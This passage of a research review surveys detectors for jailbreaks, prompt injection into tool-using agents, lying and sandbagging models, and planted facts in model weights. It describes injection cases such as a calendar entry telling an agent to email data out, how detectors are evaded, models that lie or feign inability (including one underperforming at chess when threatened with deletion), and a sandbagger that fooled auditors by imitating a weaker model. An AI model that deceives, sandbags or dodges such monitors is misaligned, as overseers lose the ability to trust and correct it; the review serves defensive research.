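None of the detectors described here was tested on a model trained this way, so we can only infer how the training would affect them. Successful training should make the model consistently refuse many borderline prompts. Altered copies of those prompts would then produce fewer splits, and a detector that relies on splits would catch fewer attempts. The jailbreaks that still work might be mostly those that work every time, which also produce few splits. But a model less sensitive to wording might also answer harmless prompts more consistently. Fewer false alarms would let an operator lower the threshold and catch some of the attempts that would otherwise be missed. Even if splits become a weaker signal,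 an operator would probably accept that in exchange for far fewer successful attacks.

### Attempts, successes and real conflicts

Much of the apparent disagreement among these studies comes from how they treat an attack that the model refuses:

| Detector | Target of the test | Result | Treatment of a refused attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailGuard | Successes | 86% caught | Left out |
| NegBLEURT Forest | Successes | 100% caught | Should raise no alarm |
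| SENTRY | Successes | 33–100% caught, depending on the model | Should raise no alarm |
| Wrapper monitor | Successes | 95.9% caught | Left out |
| Wrapper monitor | Attempts | 81.5% caught | Counts as a miss if not flagged |
| Semantic entropy | Attempts | 2–15% caught | Counts as a miss if not flagged |
| DoubtProbe | Attempts, scored by whether they succeed | Success rate cut from 23.7% to 3.3% | Counts as stopped |

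SENTRY reports that uncertainty reveals jailbreaks, and "The Consistency Confound", which studies semantic entropy, reports that it doesn't. But both find that refusals are highly uniform. When the detector doesn't flag a prompt that the model refused, SENTRY counts this as correct, and "The Consistency Confound" counts it as a failure.

Results for JailGuard conflict. Sleem and colleagues ran it on their own prompts and found that it caught only 8 percent of successful attacks on Llama 2 and 42 percent on Gemma 2, whereas Zhang and colleagues originally reported 86 percent on GPT-3.5. Both papers measured detection of successful attacks, so a difference in what they counted can't explain the gap. The threshold might explain it, because Zhang and colleagues set theirs for GPT-3.5 and advise retuning it for other models. The rerun may also have left something out. Its published scores imply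 that JailGuard flagged just three of 87 failed attacks on Llama 2, although JailGuard's rule about unanimous refusals should have flagged every attack that the model consistently refused. Sleem and colleagues say that missing details make JailGuard hard to reproduce. The 86 percent comes from one tuned system, so there is little reason to expect it from an untuned one.

SmoothLLM also performed differently in two studies that used it as a rival method. In the JailGuard experiments, the best version of SmoothLLM caught 45 percent of attacks and flagged about 6 percent of harmless prompts. In the *DoubtProbe* experiments, it stopped nearly all attacks but refused 96 percent of harmless requests. The 96 percent figure is surprising because SmoothLLM only passes on the model's responses to altered copies of the prompt, and the undefended Qwen model refused almost no harmless requests. Heavy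 noise may have made the prompts unreadable, and a judge could then have counted replies such as "I can't make sense of this" as refusals.

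## Experiments on instructions injected into an agent's data

An agent is a language model that can call tools, such as functions that read a calendar or send an email. The software running it records where each piece of text came from, so a defender can separate what the user typed from what a tool fetched. In a jailbreak, the request and its wrapper arrive in the same message. With an injection, the defender can take away either the user's request or the fetched data, run the model again, and see whether the agent still proposes the same action. (RobustRAG uses the same knowledge to keep passages apart.)

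### Running the agent without its user

MELON, the defence by Zhu and colleagues, takes away the user's request. It makes its check after the agent proposes a tool call and before the software executes it:

1. In the original run, the model receives the user's request, the agent's earlier actions and everything the tools have returned. It proposes its next tool calls.
2. In the masked run, the model receives only the tool outputs, joined into one text, with a neutral task in place of the request. The neutral task is to summarise the text, after first following any instructions in it.
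3. MELON adds the masked run's tool calls to a store that it keeps until the user's task ends. It never executes them.
4. MELON turns each call into a short description and then into a vector. If any call from the original run has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any call in the store, MELON stops the agent.

MELON's alarm rests on an assumption about what the next action depends on. Let T be the user's task, A the agent's earlier actions, O the tool outputs and *a* the next action. In a successful attack, the next action is almost independent of T and A once O is known:

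P(a | T, A, O) ≈ P(a | O)

In ordinary work the request matters, so an action that is likely with it is very unlikely without it:

P(a | T, A, O) ≫ P(a | O)

MELON doesn't calculate these probabilities. It samples once with the request and once without, and checks whether the same action turns up.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of today's calendar, and one entry contains an instruction to email the agenda to an outside address.

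| Case | Calls with the user's request | Calls without it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean calendar | None, the agent just writes the summary | None | No alarm |
| Agent ignores the instruction | None | Email to the outside address | No alarm |
| Agent obeys at once | Email to the outside address | Email to the outside address | Alarm |
| Agent looks up a contact, then obeys | Contact lookup, later the email | Email at the first step | Alarm at the email |

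The last row shows why the store is needed. The masked run has no user task to finish, so it often carries out the injected instruction before the original run does.

MELON compares emails by recipient alone and bank transfers by recipient and amount, because the wording of a message changes from run to run. When Zhu and colleagues compared whole replies instead of tool calls, the success rate of one attack on GPT-4o rose from 0.95 to 17.33 percent. Similarity thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9 all gave about the same result.

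### MELON on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark of simulated agents for office work, banking, travel and workplace chat. Zhu and colleagues used its 97 user tasks and 629 attack cases, and worded the injected instructions in four ways. They also tested a combined version of MELON that repeats the user's request after every tool output. The table gives percentages, averaged over the four wordings where there was an attack:

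| Model | Defence | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed under attack | User tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 16.06 | 69.08 | 80.41 |
| GPT-4o | MELON | 0.24 | 58.78 | 68.04 |
| GPT-4o | Combined | 0.32 | 68.72 | 76.29 |
| o3-mini | None | 15.78 | 46.50 | 57.73 |
| o3-mini | MELON | 0.95 | 36.29 | 50.52 |
| o3-mini | Combined | 0.56 | 37.28 | 55.67 |
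| Llama-3.3-70B | None | 28.50 | 54.65 | 74.88 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MELON | 1.27 | 46.30 | 63.92 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Combined | 0.72 | 52.94 | 67.01 |

The combined version appears to have almost no drawbacks on GPT-4o, but three of the four attack wordings succeeded less than 6 percent of the time even with no defence. The fourth, which pretends to be a message from the user, succeeded 51 percent of the time. MELON cut this to about 1 percent, but the agent then completed only 33 percent of users' tasks, down from 54 percent, because an alarm ends the whole run. The combined version kept task completion at 52 percent. Repeating the user's request without MELON still let 29 percent of these attacks through, so the masked run provides most of the security. The repeated request probably helps by making the agent ignore more injections, which leaves MELON with fewer runs to stop.

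With GPT-4o, MELON raised a false alarm on nine of the 97 harmless tasks (9.28 percent). It also roughly doubles the number of model calls, although the two runs can be done in parallel.

Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that MELON missed. It missed 48 of them because it checks only tool calls, and the attacker wanted the agent to say something, such as a recommendation for an expensive purchase. In ten, the original run reused information it had already fetched while the masked run fetched it again, so the calls didn't match. In the other eight, the model made up the information it needed or called a tool that did not exist.

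Developers of rival defences got less favourable results for MELON. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average attack success rate of 10.46 percent against MELON on Llama-3.3-70B, compared with 1.27 percent in the original tests. Attacks optimised against MELON succeeded 82 percent of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The set-up clearly differed from the original, since the message posing as the user succeeded 22 percent of the time on the undefended Llama model, compared with 6 percent in the original tests. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) confirms that few attacks get past MELON on GPT-4o, but MELON interrupted 23 of the 97 harmless tasks, up from nine in the original tests.

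### A question with a known answer

Known-answer detection replaces the user's request with a test instruction. Liu, Jia, Geng and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, credit the idea to a 2022 post by Yohei Nakajima. The detector tells a model to repeat a secret key of seven random characters and ignore the text that follows, then appends the fetched data. If the reply lacks the key, something in the data has overridden the instruction, and the detector flags the data.

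Known-answer detection compares one output with an answer that the defender chose in advance, whereas MELON checks whether the same action appears twice. Known-answer detection does not require knowing what the attacker wants. It can flag an injection that the real agent would have ignored and miss one that the agent obeys, because an injection can override the test instruction without overriding the user's task, or the reverse.

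GPT-4, used as the detector, missed between 0 and 12 percent of injections that combined several tricks, depending on the user's task. It raised no false alarms on six of the seven tasks and had a 7 percent false alarm rate on the seventh, detecting hate speech. It did much worse on some simpler injections. When the user's task was to correct grammar and the injected text was written as if that task were already finished, it missed 86 percent of cases. In those cases, GPT-4 usually repeated the key when tested, then carried out the injected task when it processed the same data for the user.

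An operator could instead put the test question in the agent's own prompt and look for the key in its final output. Zhu and colleagues describe this version of known-answer detection but exclude it from their comparison, because the agent may already have followed an injected instruction, such as one to send an email, before the operator can see that the key is missing. Screening the data in a separate query before the agent reads it avoids this delay, but shows only how the data affects the answer to the test question.

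*DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) uses separate screening and trains the detector to be easier to hijack. The training alternates between two steps. First, an optimiser searches for injections that the main model follows but that do not stop the detector from repeating the key. Further training then makes the detector stop repeating the key on those injections while still repeating it on clean data. In tests on seven text tasks, such as summarising and spam filtering, DataSentinel flagged almost no clean data and missed at most 7 percent of injections from any existing attack.

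The detector was less effective when the injected task was the same as the user's. For example, a spammer who wants a filter to answer "not spam" may only need to reword the message, leaving no injected instruction for the detector to follow.

The results did not carry over well to agents. On AgentDojo, He and colleagues found that DataSentinel lowered the average attack success rate only from 15.48 to 11.82 percent on Llama-3.3-70B, and from 16.89 to 13.95 percent on Gemini 2.5 Flash. On the Llama model, DataSentinel stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that combined familiar phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" with other tricks, but only about a tenth of those that posed as messages from the user. He and colleagues think such detectors learn the wording of known attacks. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) describes a structural flaw in known-answer detection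 that further training does not easily fix.

### When the action depends on both the user and the data

MELON's assumption fails when the harmful action depends on the user's request. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the rent, and a forged email in the inbox gives the attacker's account number as the landlord's but contains no instruction. In the original run the model pays the attacker, while in the masked run it only summarises the email because nobody has asked for a payment. The two runs differ, so MELON does not detect the attack.

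The assumption also fails on harmless tasks where the user tells the agent to follow a document. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill saved in a file, and the bill contains instructions to transfer money to a given account. The masked run follows the bill and proposes the same transfer as the original run, so MELON stops the payment. All nine false alarms on GPT-4o came from tasks like this, including one where the user asked the agent to do everything on an online to-do list.

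Zhu and colleagues argue that these alarms point to real risks, since anyone who can edit the to-do list can direct the agent. That is a good reason to warn the user, but MELON would be as likely to stop a genuine bill as a forged one. The defence by He and colleagues is not meant to cover tasks that give a document full control of the agent. Excluding these tasks, along with attacks that only change what the agent says, removed four of 96 user tasks and 62 of 944 attack cases from their tests.

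The title of Zhu and colleagues' paper calls MELON provable, but the proof doesn't remove this difficulty. It covers a version that uses *n* different neutral tasks and averages the similarity scores. If harmless actions have an expected similarity μ below the threshold θ, the probability of a false alarm is at most

exp(−2n(θ − μ)²)

With 100 neutral tasks, θ = 0.5 and μ = 0.3, the bound on the false-alarm probability is about 0.03 percent. A matching bound applies to missed attacks if their expected similarity is above the threshold. The genuine bill and the forged email are on the wrong sides of the threshold, so more runs would make a wrong result more certain in both cases. The bound also assumes that the runs' errors are independent, although all the runs use the same model and data.

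### Keeping the request and changing the data

Three defences from 2026 do not rely on removing the request alone. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, remove each piece of context in turn whenever the agent proposes a consequential action, such as sending or deleting something. The influence of a piece X on the action *a*, given the full context C, is

Δ(X) = log P(a | C) − log P(a | C without X)

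Suppose the model gives an outgoing email a probability of 0.6 with everything present, 0.5 without the user's request and 0.001 without the calendar entry. The request has an influence of about 0.18 and the entry about 6.4. CausalArmor divides such scores by the length of the action and, at its basic setting, intervenes when outside text has more influence than the user's request. It then cleans that text, blanks out the agent's earlier reasoning and has the agent generate a new action. A smaller model calculates the probabilities to reduce computation.

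AttriGuard (He et al.) keeps the user's request unchanged and weakens any commands in the data. A language model rewrites structured data as plain prose and turns "You should send the report" into "The text states that the report should be sent." The agent's model then chooses its next action again, using the rewritten data. AttriGuard treats disagreement between the two runs as a sign of an attack, so it blocks a tool call if the second run doesn't propose the same tool. If the tool matches but the details differ, a judge model decides whether the call still fits the user's task.

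No attack succeeded against AttriGuard in He and colleagues' main AgentDojo tests, which covered four models and four fixed attack wordings. An agent using AttriGuard took about three times as long as an undefended one. AttriGuard also lowered Llama-3.3-70B's completion of harmless travel tasks by about 20 percentage points. Those tasks can need up to 18 tool calls, and the model's choices varied between runs even without an attack.

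AgentSentry compares up to four runs after each tool result, with the user's request either present or replaced by a probe, and with the data either original or cleaned. In one attack that Zhang and colleagues traced, the user asked for a lunch event, and a calendar entry told the agent to read the user's unread email, forward it to an outsider and delete the sent copy. The agent first looked up a contact and created the event, and it proposed both actions whether or not the calendar entry was cleaned. It then proposed reading the email, but only when the injected instruction was present. AgentSentry blocked that call and let the agent finish from the cleaned data.

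Its developers also ran the other defences on AgentDojo. These are the ranges across GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and Qwen3-Max, in percent:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks interrupted | User tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26–39 | 0 | 40–58 |
| MELON | 1–2 | 14–24 | 28–41 |
| MELON, combined version | 1–2 | 16–29 | 38–53 |
| CausalArmor | 12–13 | 45–66 | 48–56 |
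| AttriGuard | 2–7 | 21–26 | 68–75 |
| AgentSentry | 0 | 2–5 | 72–82 |

AttriGuard and CausalArmor report better results for their own systems, so AgentSentry's lead over them may partly reflect who ran the tests. The advantage of cleaning the data over ending the run has firmer support. When Zhang and colleagues made AgentSentry end the run at each alarm, every attack still failed, but the share of office tasks completed under attack fell from 92 to 55 percent.

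AgentSentry roughly doubled running time. It was weaker on longer tasks, where an injection might take effect many steps later. On those tasks, 11 of 96 attacks succeeded, and it interrupted 9 of 96 harmless tasks. In a separate test with attacks aimed at its mechanism, only two succeeded, and both stated a false recipient as an ordinary fact, much like the forged rent email.

### Influence is not permission

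*Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these signals can separate what caused an action from what the user allowed. Suppose a user asks an agent to send money to Alice. The account number may be in the request, or the agent may have to look it up with a banking tool. The user has authorised the same transfer either way, but outside data influences it more in the second case.

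The researchers built 24 such pairs and scored them with a reconstruction of CausalArmor's measure, in which a lower score is more suspicious. Moving the number from the request to the tool lowered the score in all 24 pairs, by an average of 1.18 when a Llama model did the scoring. Changing the recipient to an attacker lowered it by only a further 0.53. The score contains information about attacks, but a threshold that flagged none of the authorised actions caught only 25 percent of the unauthorised ones, or 37.5 percent with a Gemma model. Because the researchers wrote these actions themselves, the figures describe how the measure behaves, not how often agents encounter the problem.

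AttriGuard had similar trouble on these cases. It blocked 47.1 percent of authorised actions and 36.3 percent of unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Its judge blocked 85 percent of the unauthorised calls it reviewed and 66 percent of the authorised ones. But more of the unauthorised calls exactly matched the second run, and AttriGuard let those through without sending them to the judge.

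AttriGuard was more useful when Ahad and colleagues let agents work through 14 ordinary AgentDojo tasks. When outside text contradicted the user, the unauthorised outcome occurred in 17 of 70 runs without AttriGuard and two of 70 with it. After 12 of the 13 unauthorised actions it blocked, the agent went on to do what the user had asked. AttriGuard also blocked nine authorised actions, and the user did not get the authorised result in any of those cases.

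## Experiments on models that lie or hide what they can do

Detectives often treat a changed story as a sign of lying. Pär Anders Granhag and Leif Strömwall, psychologists in Sweden, tested this idea around 2000 by interviewing people several times about the same event. The liars' accounts were about as consistent as the truth-tellers'. Granhag and Strömwall suggested that liars try to repeat what they said last time, while truth-tellers reconstruct the event from memory, so they add and drop details. Annelies Vredeveldt, Peter van Koppen and Granhag took a similar view of repeated interviews in their 2014 review, *The Inconsistent Suspect*. Liars were easier to catch when the interviewer asked questions the liars had not prepared for, or had evidence the liars did not know about.

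An interrogator has an extra advantage with a language model, because they can save the conversation just after a suspicious answer and ask each follow-up question separately from that point. The model's context never includes its replies to the other questions, so it can't adjust one reply to fit another. The context still includes the suspicious answer, though, and the model may give replies that support it.

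### Unrelated questions from a saved point

Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, found that GPT-3.5 stood by its lies more than 80 percent of the time under questioning, without any instruction to do so. It never admitted to one when asked "Did you just lie?" They therefore built a detector that asks about other things:

1. Save the conversation after the suspected lie.
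2. Ask a fixed yes/no question, record the reply and return to the saved point. Do this for 48 questions.
3. Feed the replies to a logistic regression, a simple classifier that gives each reply a weight and returns the probability that the earlier answer was a lie.

Half of the questions mention lying ("Does it sometimes feel good to lie?"). Ten ask for plain facts, such as whether Venezuela is in Asia. The other 14 have no right answer. For example, one asks the model to pick randomly between yes and no, and another is in an invented language. The classifier learns from labelled examples which replies tend to come after lies. The questions are not entailment probes, because the suspected lie doesn't imply any particular answer to them.

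The researchers counted a wrong answer as a lie only if the model got the same question right under an ordinary prompt. They collected 1,280 lies and 1,280 honest answers by telling GPT-3.5 to lie or be honest, and trained a classifier on 70 percent of them. Its average AUROC was above 0.99 on topics left out of the training data. Without retraining, it scored between 0.94 and 1.00 on four versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned to lie, and 0.88 and 0.80 on two smaller models prompted to lie. Its scores on nine fine-tuned versions of LLaMA, an open-weight model, ranged from 0.46 to 1.00.

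The detector did less well, with an AUROC of 0.76, when the model had a motive to lie but had not been told to. In one such role-play, a pet-shop salesperson with a quota to meet tells a customer that an unhealthy breed of dog is known for its robust health.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also trained a separate detector on each kind of question. In the table, the first AUROC uses only the yes/no replies, and the second uses the probabilities that the model gave to "yes" and "no":

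| Test | Questions about lying | Factual questions | Questions with no right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies about one topic only | 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.68 / 0.71 | 0.55 / 0.99 |
| Role-play with a motive to lie | 0.71 / 0.85 | 0.53 / 0.64 | 0.62 / 0.81 |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | 0.46 / 0.73 | 0.44 / 0.77 | 0.57 / 0.53 |
| Other models, prompted to lie | 0.82 / 0.91 | 0.70 / 0.77 | 0.78 / 0.75 |
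| Other models, fine-tuned to lie | 0.88 / 0.87 | 0.89 / 0.97 | 0.85 / 0.92 |

The questions with no right answer are the most promising against a skilled liar, because there is no obvious way to prepare for them. But when the lies were about a single topic, these questions worked only with access to the probabilities. With text alone, detection was close to chance. Factual questions were weak in the role-plays, probably because a speaker who lies to sell a dog has no reason to answer a geography question wrongly.

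The detector seems to respond more to a model's readiness to keep lying than to the lie itself. Across a range of prompts, its score correlated strongly (0.84 to 0.96) with how often the model lied in its later answers. It raised false alarms when the model was prompted to lie but had not yet done so, and it missed lies when the model was prompted to be truthful from then on. When the researchers replaced an honest model's correct answers with wrong ones, the score stayed low. The method can therefore distinguish a lie from a mistake, which resampling cannot do, but it may well miss a model that tells one lie and is otherwise honest. Pacchiardi and colleagues say they don't know why the questions with no right answer work across different models.

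### Models with something to hide

Developers worry more about models that acquired a secret in training than about models that lie on instruction, though the latter are easier to test. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested both kinds at the UK's AI Security Institute. They retrained the unrelated-questions detector for each model, using the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Its median AUROC was 0.93 on prompted lies and 0.62 on models trained to lie. Half of the prompts for the prompted lies told the model to keep up the pretence if challenged, so a warning about follow-up questions did not defeat the detector.

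The detector's balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, fell from 0.85 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. Part of this fall comes from the alarm threshold, which Cooney and colleagues set so that 1 percent of ordinary chat replies would exceed it. The detector also did badly when they gave an untrained model the same kind of secret through a prompt, so the kind of lie was at least part of the problem. Two detectors that use the model's activations also did much worse on the trained models.

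A judge model that read the lying models' written reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. This comparison favours the judge, because the researchers kept only cases where the reasoning showed that the lying model knew the truth.

A test of lie detection needs models that have been shown to hold the belief they hide. A model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may have learned the sentence as a reflex, and in neither case is it lying. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of existing model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. One earlier model, trained to believe that its user was a woman, still assumed a man 23 percent of the time in their tests. Showing that a model holds a hidden belief is itself a kind of lie detection, so these tests can include only lies that somebody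 already has some way to detect.

Their own check on one group of models was close to an entailment probe. Each model had learned to treat the user as either a woman or a man and to deny knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, a model that treated the user as a woman wrote *je suis allée*, with the feminine ending. Across many such tasks, the better of two base models acted on the hidden belief 78 percent of the time, including cases where the belief appeared only in the reasoning. The researchers used these questions to verify the belief, not as a detector. An auditor who used them for detection would first have to guess what the secret was about.

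Another model deliberately does badly at mathematics in English but performs normally in every other language. No number of English paraphrases would expose this, because the language stays the same, but translating the questions into French and scoring the answers should expose it quickly.

### When a contradiction is not a lie

Researchers can also use contradiction to define a lie. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, asked open-weight models a question neutrally, asked it again under some pressure, and treated a conflict between the answers as a candidate lie. In one setting, a model picked the right chess move when told it was a strong player, but picked a worse move and stood by it when told that too high a rating would lead to its deletion.

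GPT-5 then reviewed the cases with full information about the correct answers, and about a quarter of the labels changed. Many of the mistaken labels involved sycophancy, where a model drops a correct answer to agree with the user. A hint about the user's opinion sometimes changed the answer at random, either towards the opinion or away from it, so counting every change towards it as sycophancy labelled random changes as lies.

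A model can consistently contradict itself without lying or hiding anything. Hopkins and colleagues point out that a model playing a company's press officer may hold different beliefs about a product recall in that role. A model may also be unable to tell what caused its own answer. When the researchers marked a wrong option with a star, some models chose it and then justified the choice from the content of the question. If the process that wrote the explanation had no access to the star's effect, the model may not have been concealing anything.

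They used these cases to fine-tune Google's Gemma 3 models to answer "Did you lie?" about a transcript. These detectors had an AUROC of 0.95 on familiar kinds of lie but only about 0.70 to 0.75 on new ones, where they barely beat prompting the model without fine-tuning. Training on one form of denied ability helped them detect deliberately bad chess, but detectors trained on other kinds of lie hardly detected sandbagging. The researchers conclude that the detectors had learned the surface form of each setting.

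A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, reached 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompting and no training. GPT-3.5's failure to admit anything is therefore a poor guide to newer models. But some of the transcripts make the task easy because they include an explicit instruction to lie.

### Feigned inability and C³

A sandbagging model has to produce a failure on every question, rather than defend a single story. C³, the detector from *Same Question, Different Lies*, looks for failures that change with the wording. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues compare the model to an employee who wants to look just capable enough to keep the job, but not so capable that they are given more work.

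Suppose a tester asks a model, in several different wordings, how many grams of salt are in two litres of a 3 percent solution. The correct answer is 60. If the model confuses percent with parts per thousand, it will answer 6 every time. If it can work out the correct answer but is hiding it, it might answer 6 the first time, 90 the second, and then reply that information is missing.

C³ averages the cosine distances between the answers' embeddings. If the average covers every pair of k answers with vectors v₁ to vₖ, the score is

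C = [2 / (k(k − 1))] · Σ (1 − cos(vᵢ, vⱼ)), summed over all pairs with i < j

Five paraphrases give ten pairs of answers, and the score is the average distance across those pairs. If four answers are identical and the fifth is at a distance of 0.5 from each of them, the score is 4 × 0.5 / 10 = 0.2. If all five are 0.5 apart, it is 0.5. The method needs no examples of sandbagging and no access to the model's internals. Lin and colleagues say the framework can also use other distance measures and other ways of combining the distances.

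*Same Question, Different Lies* tests C³ on models prompted to sandbag and models fine-tuned to do it. Some set-ups explicitly told the models to underperform, and others were more natural. The paper reports that C³ separated sandbagging from honest answers in cases where other black-box methods failed.

Consistency checks can misjudge both honest and deceptive models. An honest model that guesses at random will give inconsistent answers, as Farquhar and colleagues found when models invented facts, and may look deceptive. A deceptive model will look honest if it always replies "I don't know" or always makes the same deliberate mistake.

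### A rival that had learned to recognise models

*When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, a companion paper by the same researchers, first examines a rival approach, which trains a classifier on embeddings of deceptive and honest text and then applies it to a model's answers on a test. The classifier caught 89 percent of sandbagging when the deceptive and honest answers came from a mixture of models, but 2 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 0 to 8) when both came from the same model.

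The classifier had learned to recognise which model wrote the text. If most of the deceptive examples come from one model and most of the honest ones from another, a difference in style is enough to separate them. The classifier could also distinguish between two models that were both honest. In a second method, a trusted model reads the answers and rates how suspicious they are. Its ratings mostly tracked whether the answers were wrong (absolute correlation 0.66), so an honest but weak model would look deceptive.

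Cross-context consistency has 67 percent recall at a 5 percent false positive rate, which is a real but moderate signal. If those rates applied to a whole model, and an evaluator initially saw a 10 percent chance that it was sandbagging, an alarm would raise that estimate to about 60 percent. No alarm would lower it to about 4 percent, which might not reassure an evaluator deciding how many safeguards a dangerous model needs.

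Same-model comparisons remove differences in style but can confound honesty with correctness. The honest answers come from a model that has the ability, so many will be correct, and correct answers tend to agree with one another. A detector could then score well by separating right answers from wrong ones, even if it could not tell feigned inability from real inability. The companion paper recommends that future tests also control for correctness. Comparing only wrong answers, some feigned and some honest, would test the premise of C³ directly.

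### An auditing game that the sandbaggers won

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, one team prepared five models and another, the blue team, had to work out which were hiding their abilities. Two were sandbaggers. The other three were benign, but two of those had odd habits meant to attract suspicion. The blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations. It then got another 80, with permission to train the models. Taylor and colleagues report how strongly it believed that each model was sandbagging:

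| Model | What it was | Belief before training the models | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on one computer-security task | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, sometimes changed language | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign small model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The team classified only Oak correctly in the first phase, and only Cedar and Maple in the second. At one point it declared Cedar the only model fit for release. The team's percentages probably overstate its confidence, because winning required at least 90 percent on every sandbagger.

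Cedar escaped detection because it had learned to imitate the answers of a real, weaker model. On one question about counting musical instruments, Cedar gave the correct answer, 11, when the prompt contained its password. Without the password, it wrote a muddled list and answered 8, much as the weaker model wrote a similar list and answered 6. Nothing in Cedar's transcripts looked deliberate. The benign models, meanwhile, attracted suspicion for harmless reasons. For example, an AI agent reading Baobab's transcripts judged a score of 49.9 percent to be suspiciously close to half.

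The blue team had done much better in an easier practice game. The two sandbagging models in that game were trained on examples of a model told to underperform, and some of their mistakes were obviously intentional. The team identified one of them, became moderately suspicious of the other, and accused none of the three benign models.

The auditing game and the C³ results are compatible. The blue team's methods included a search for inconsistent mistakes, but none of the techniques that Taylor and colleagues list compares answers across paraphrases. The type of model also matters, because C³ relies on a pretender making a fresh choice each time. The intentional mistakes in the practice game involve such a choice, but imitating a weaker model does not. If the imitation is good, the model's answers should vary across paraphrases about as much as the weaker model's do, and C³ should have little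 to detect. Lin and colleagues also tested fine-tuned sandbaggers, so the deciding factor is not fine-tuning alone but whether it produces a habit of underperforming or a faithful copy of real weakness. Cedar and Oak are public, so researchers can check this prediction.

*Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) calls C³ the strongest current black-box detector but does not test it.

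Evaluators also cannot be sure which kind of model they will be testing. Taylor and colleagues say that training a model directly to sandbag represents the case of a developer who wants to fool evaluators, and that such a model may be harder to detect than one that picks up the behaviour by accident. A model that reasons about its strategy might reveal it in that reasoning, or it might resist the tests more actively.

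The most effective method in the game was to train each model on a single correct demonstration of the task, which always restored the sandbaggers' performance. This removes sandbagging well but detects it less reliably, because some benign models improved too. In a test after the game, the training raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points on a task where its password raised it by only 13. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a later method, a small trained add-on that makes a model describe behaviours it has learned. With the add-on, Cedar and Oak reported sandbagging more often than any non-sandbagging model did, but they did not describe what they were hiding. Both methods require access to the model's weights, which an outside evaluator may not have.

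### Deliberately useless answers

Some models underperform in a different way on harmful requests. Rather than refuse, they give answers that seem to comply but are subtly wrong or otherwise useless. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, presented at the ICLR 2026 conference, reports that these answers fooled every output-based jailbreak monitor in its tests. Models in the same family differed unpredictably in how often they did this, and more capable models did it better. Classifiers that read the models' internal activations could reliably identify the false answers.

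In these cases the attack has failed and the answer is false, but a monitor records a successful jailbreak. Experiments on jailbreak detectors that used an automated judge to decide which attacks had worked may also have counted some useless answers as successes.

Nobody appears to have published a test of a cross-query check on such answers. The reasoning behind C³ suggests one might work, because a model that invents false details may invent different ones when the request is reworded. But a model could also give the same false details every time, and honest answers to a broad request vary too. If a check did work, attackers could also use it to find out which answers were fake.

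*Model organisms of sandbagging in the wild* reports the closest experiment, which compares answers to medical questions with and without a malicious context. In a simplified example, the user asks for the best antidepressants and mentions a plan to rob a bank. The model objects to the robbery and then answers the medical question. Answers given in a malicious context were shorter, made fewer points and scored lower on a benchmark, even after the researchers excluded replies that dwelt on the ethics. Paired queries can therefore reveal withheld help when results are averaged over many questions. However, the experiment measured how much the models left out, and a deliberately false answer can be as long and detailed as an honest one.

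## Experiments on models with planted facts or hidden triggers

Someone can also make a model misbehave by altering its weights, the numbers it learned in training, to plant a false fact or a hidden trigger. Entailment probes can often expose a crudely planted fact, but they do much worse against hidden triggers and carefully planted facts.

### Editing one fact

Knowledge editing changes what a model says about a single fact without retraining the whole model. Researchers write the fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Lionel Messi, plays for, Inter Miami", and replace the object. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reviews the main methods, including ROME, which treats part of the network as a memory that links subjects to facts and makes a small change to the weights so that the subject retrieves the new object. Researchers have traditionally tested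 whether the edited model gives the new answer, gives it for paraphrased questions too, and keeps unrelated answers the same. An edit that passes these tests will usually also pass a consistency check based on paraphrases.

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested the facts that depend on the edited one. They wrote 4,000 edits, each with roughly 19 to 27 follow-up questions on average. One edit gives the musician Prince a false sibling, Nicholas Carminowe:

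| Kind of question | Example | Correct result after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Logical consequence | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Prince |
| Two steps, through the new object | What do Prince's siblings do? | Includes Carminowe's profession |
| Two steps, through another subject | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Includes Carminowe |
| Alias | Who are Prince Roger Nelson's siblings? | Includes Carminowe |
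| Other correct answers | Which other siblings does Prince have? | Still includes Tyka Nelson |
| Other relations | Who is Prince's mother? | No change |

The researchers counted only edits that had worked and questions the model had answered correctly beforehand. The editing methods averaged between 38 and 66 percent accuracy. The models handled aliases correctly at least 86.8 percent of the time in every setting. But after ROME edited GPT-2, the model correctly answered only 27 percent of the questions about logical consequences and 38 percent of each kind of two-step question. It also kept only 38 percent of the other relations intact, so the edit damaged facts it should not have touched.

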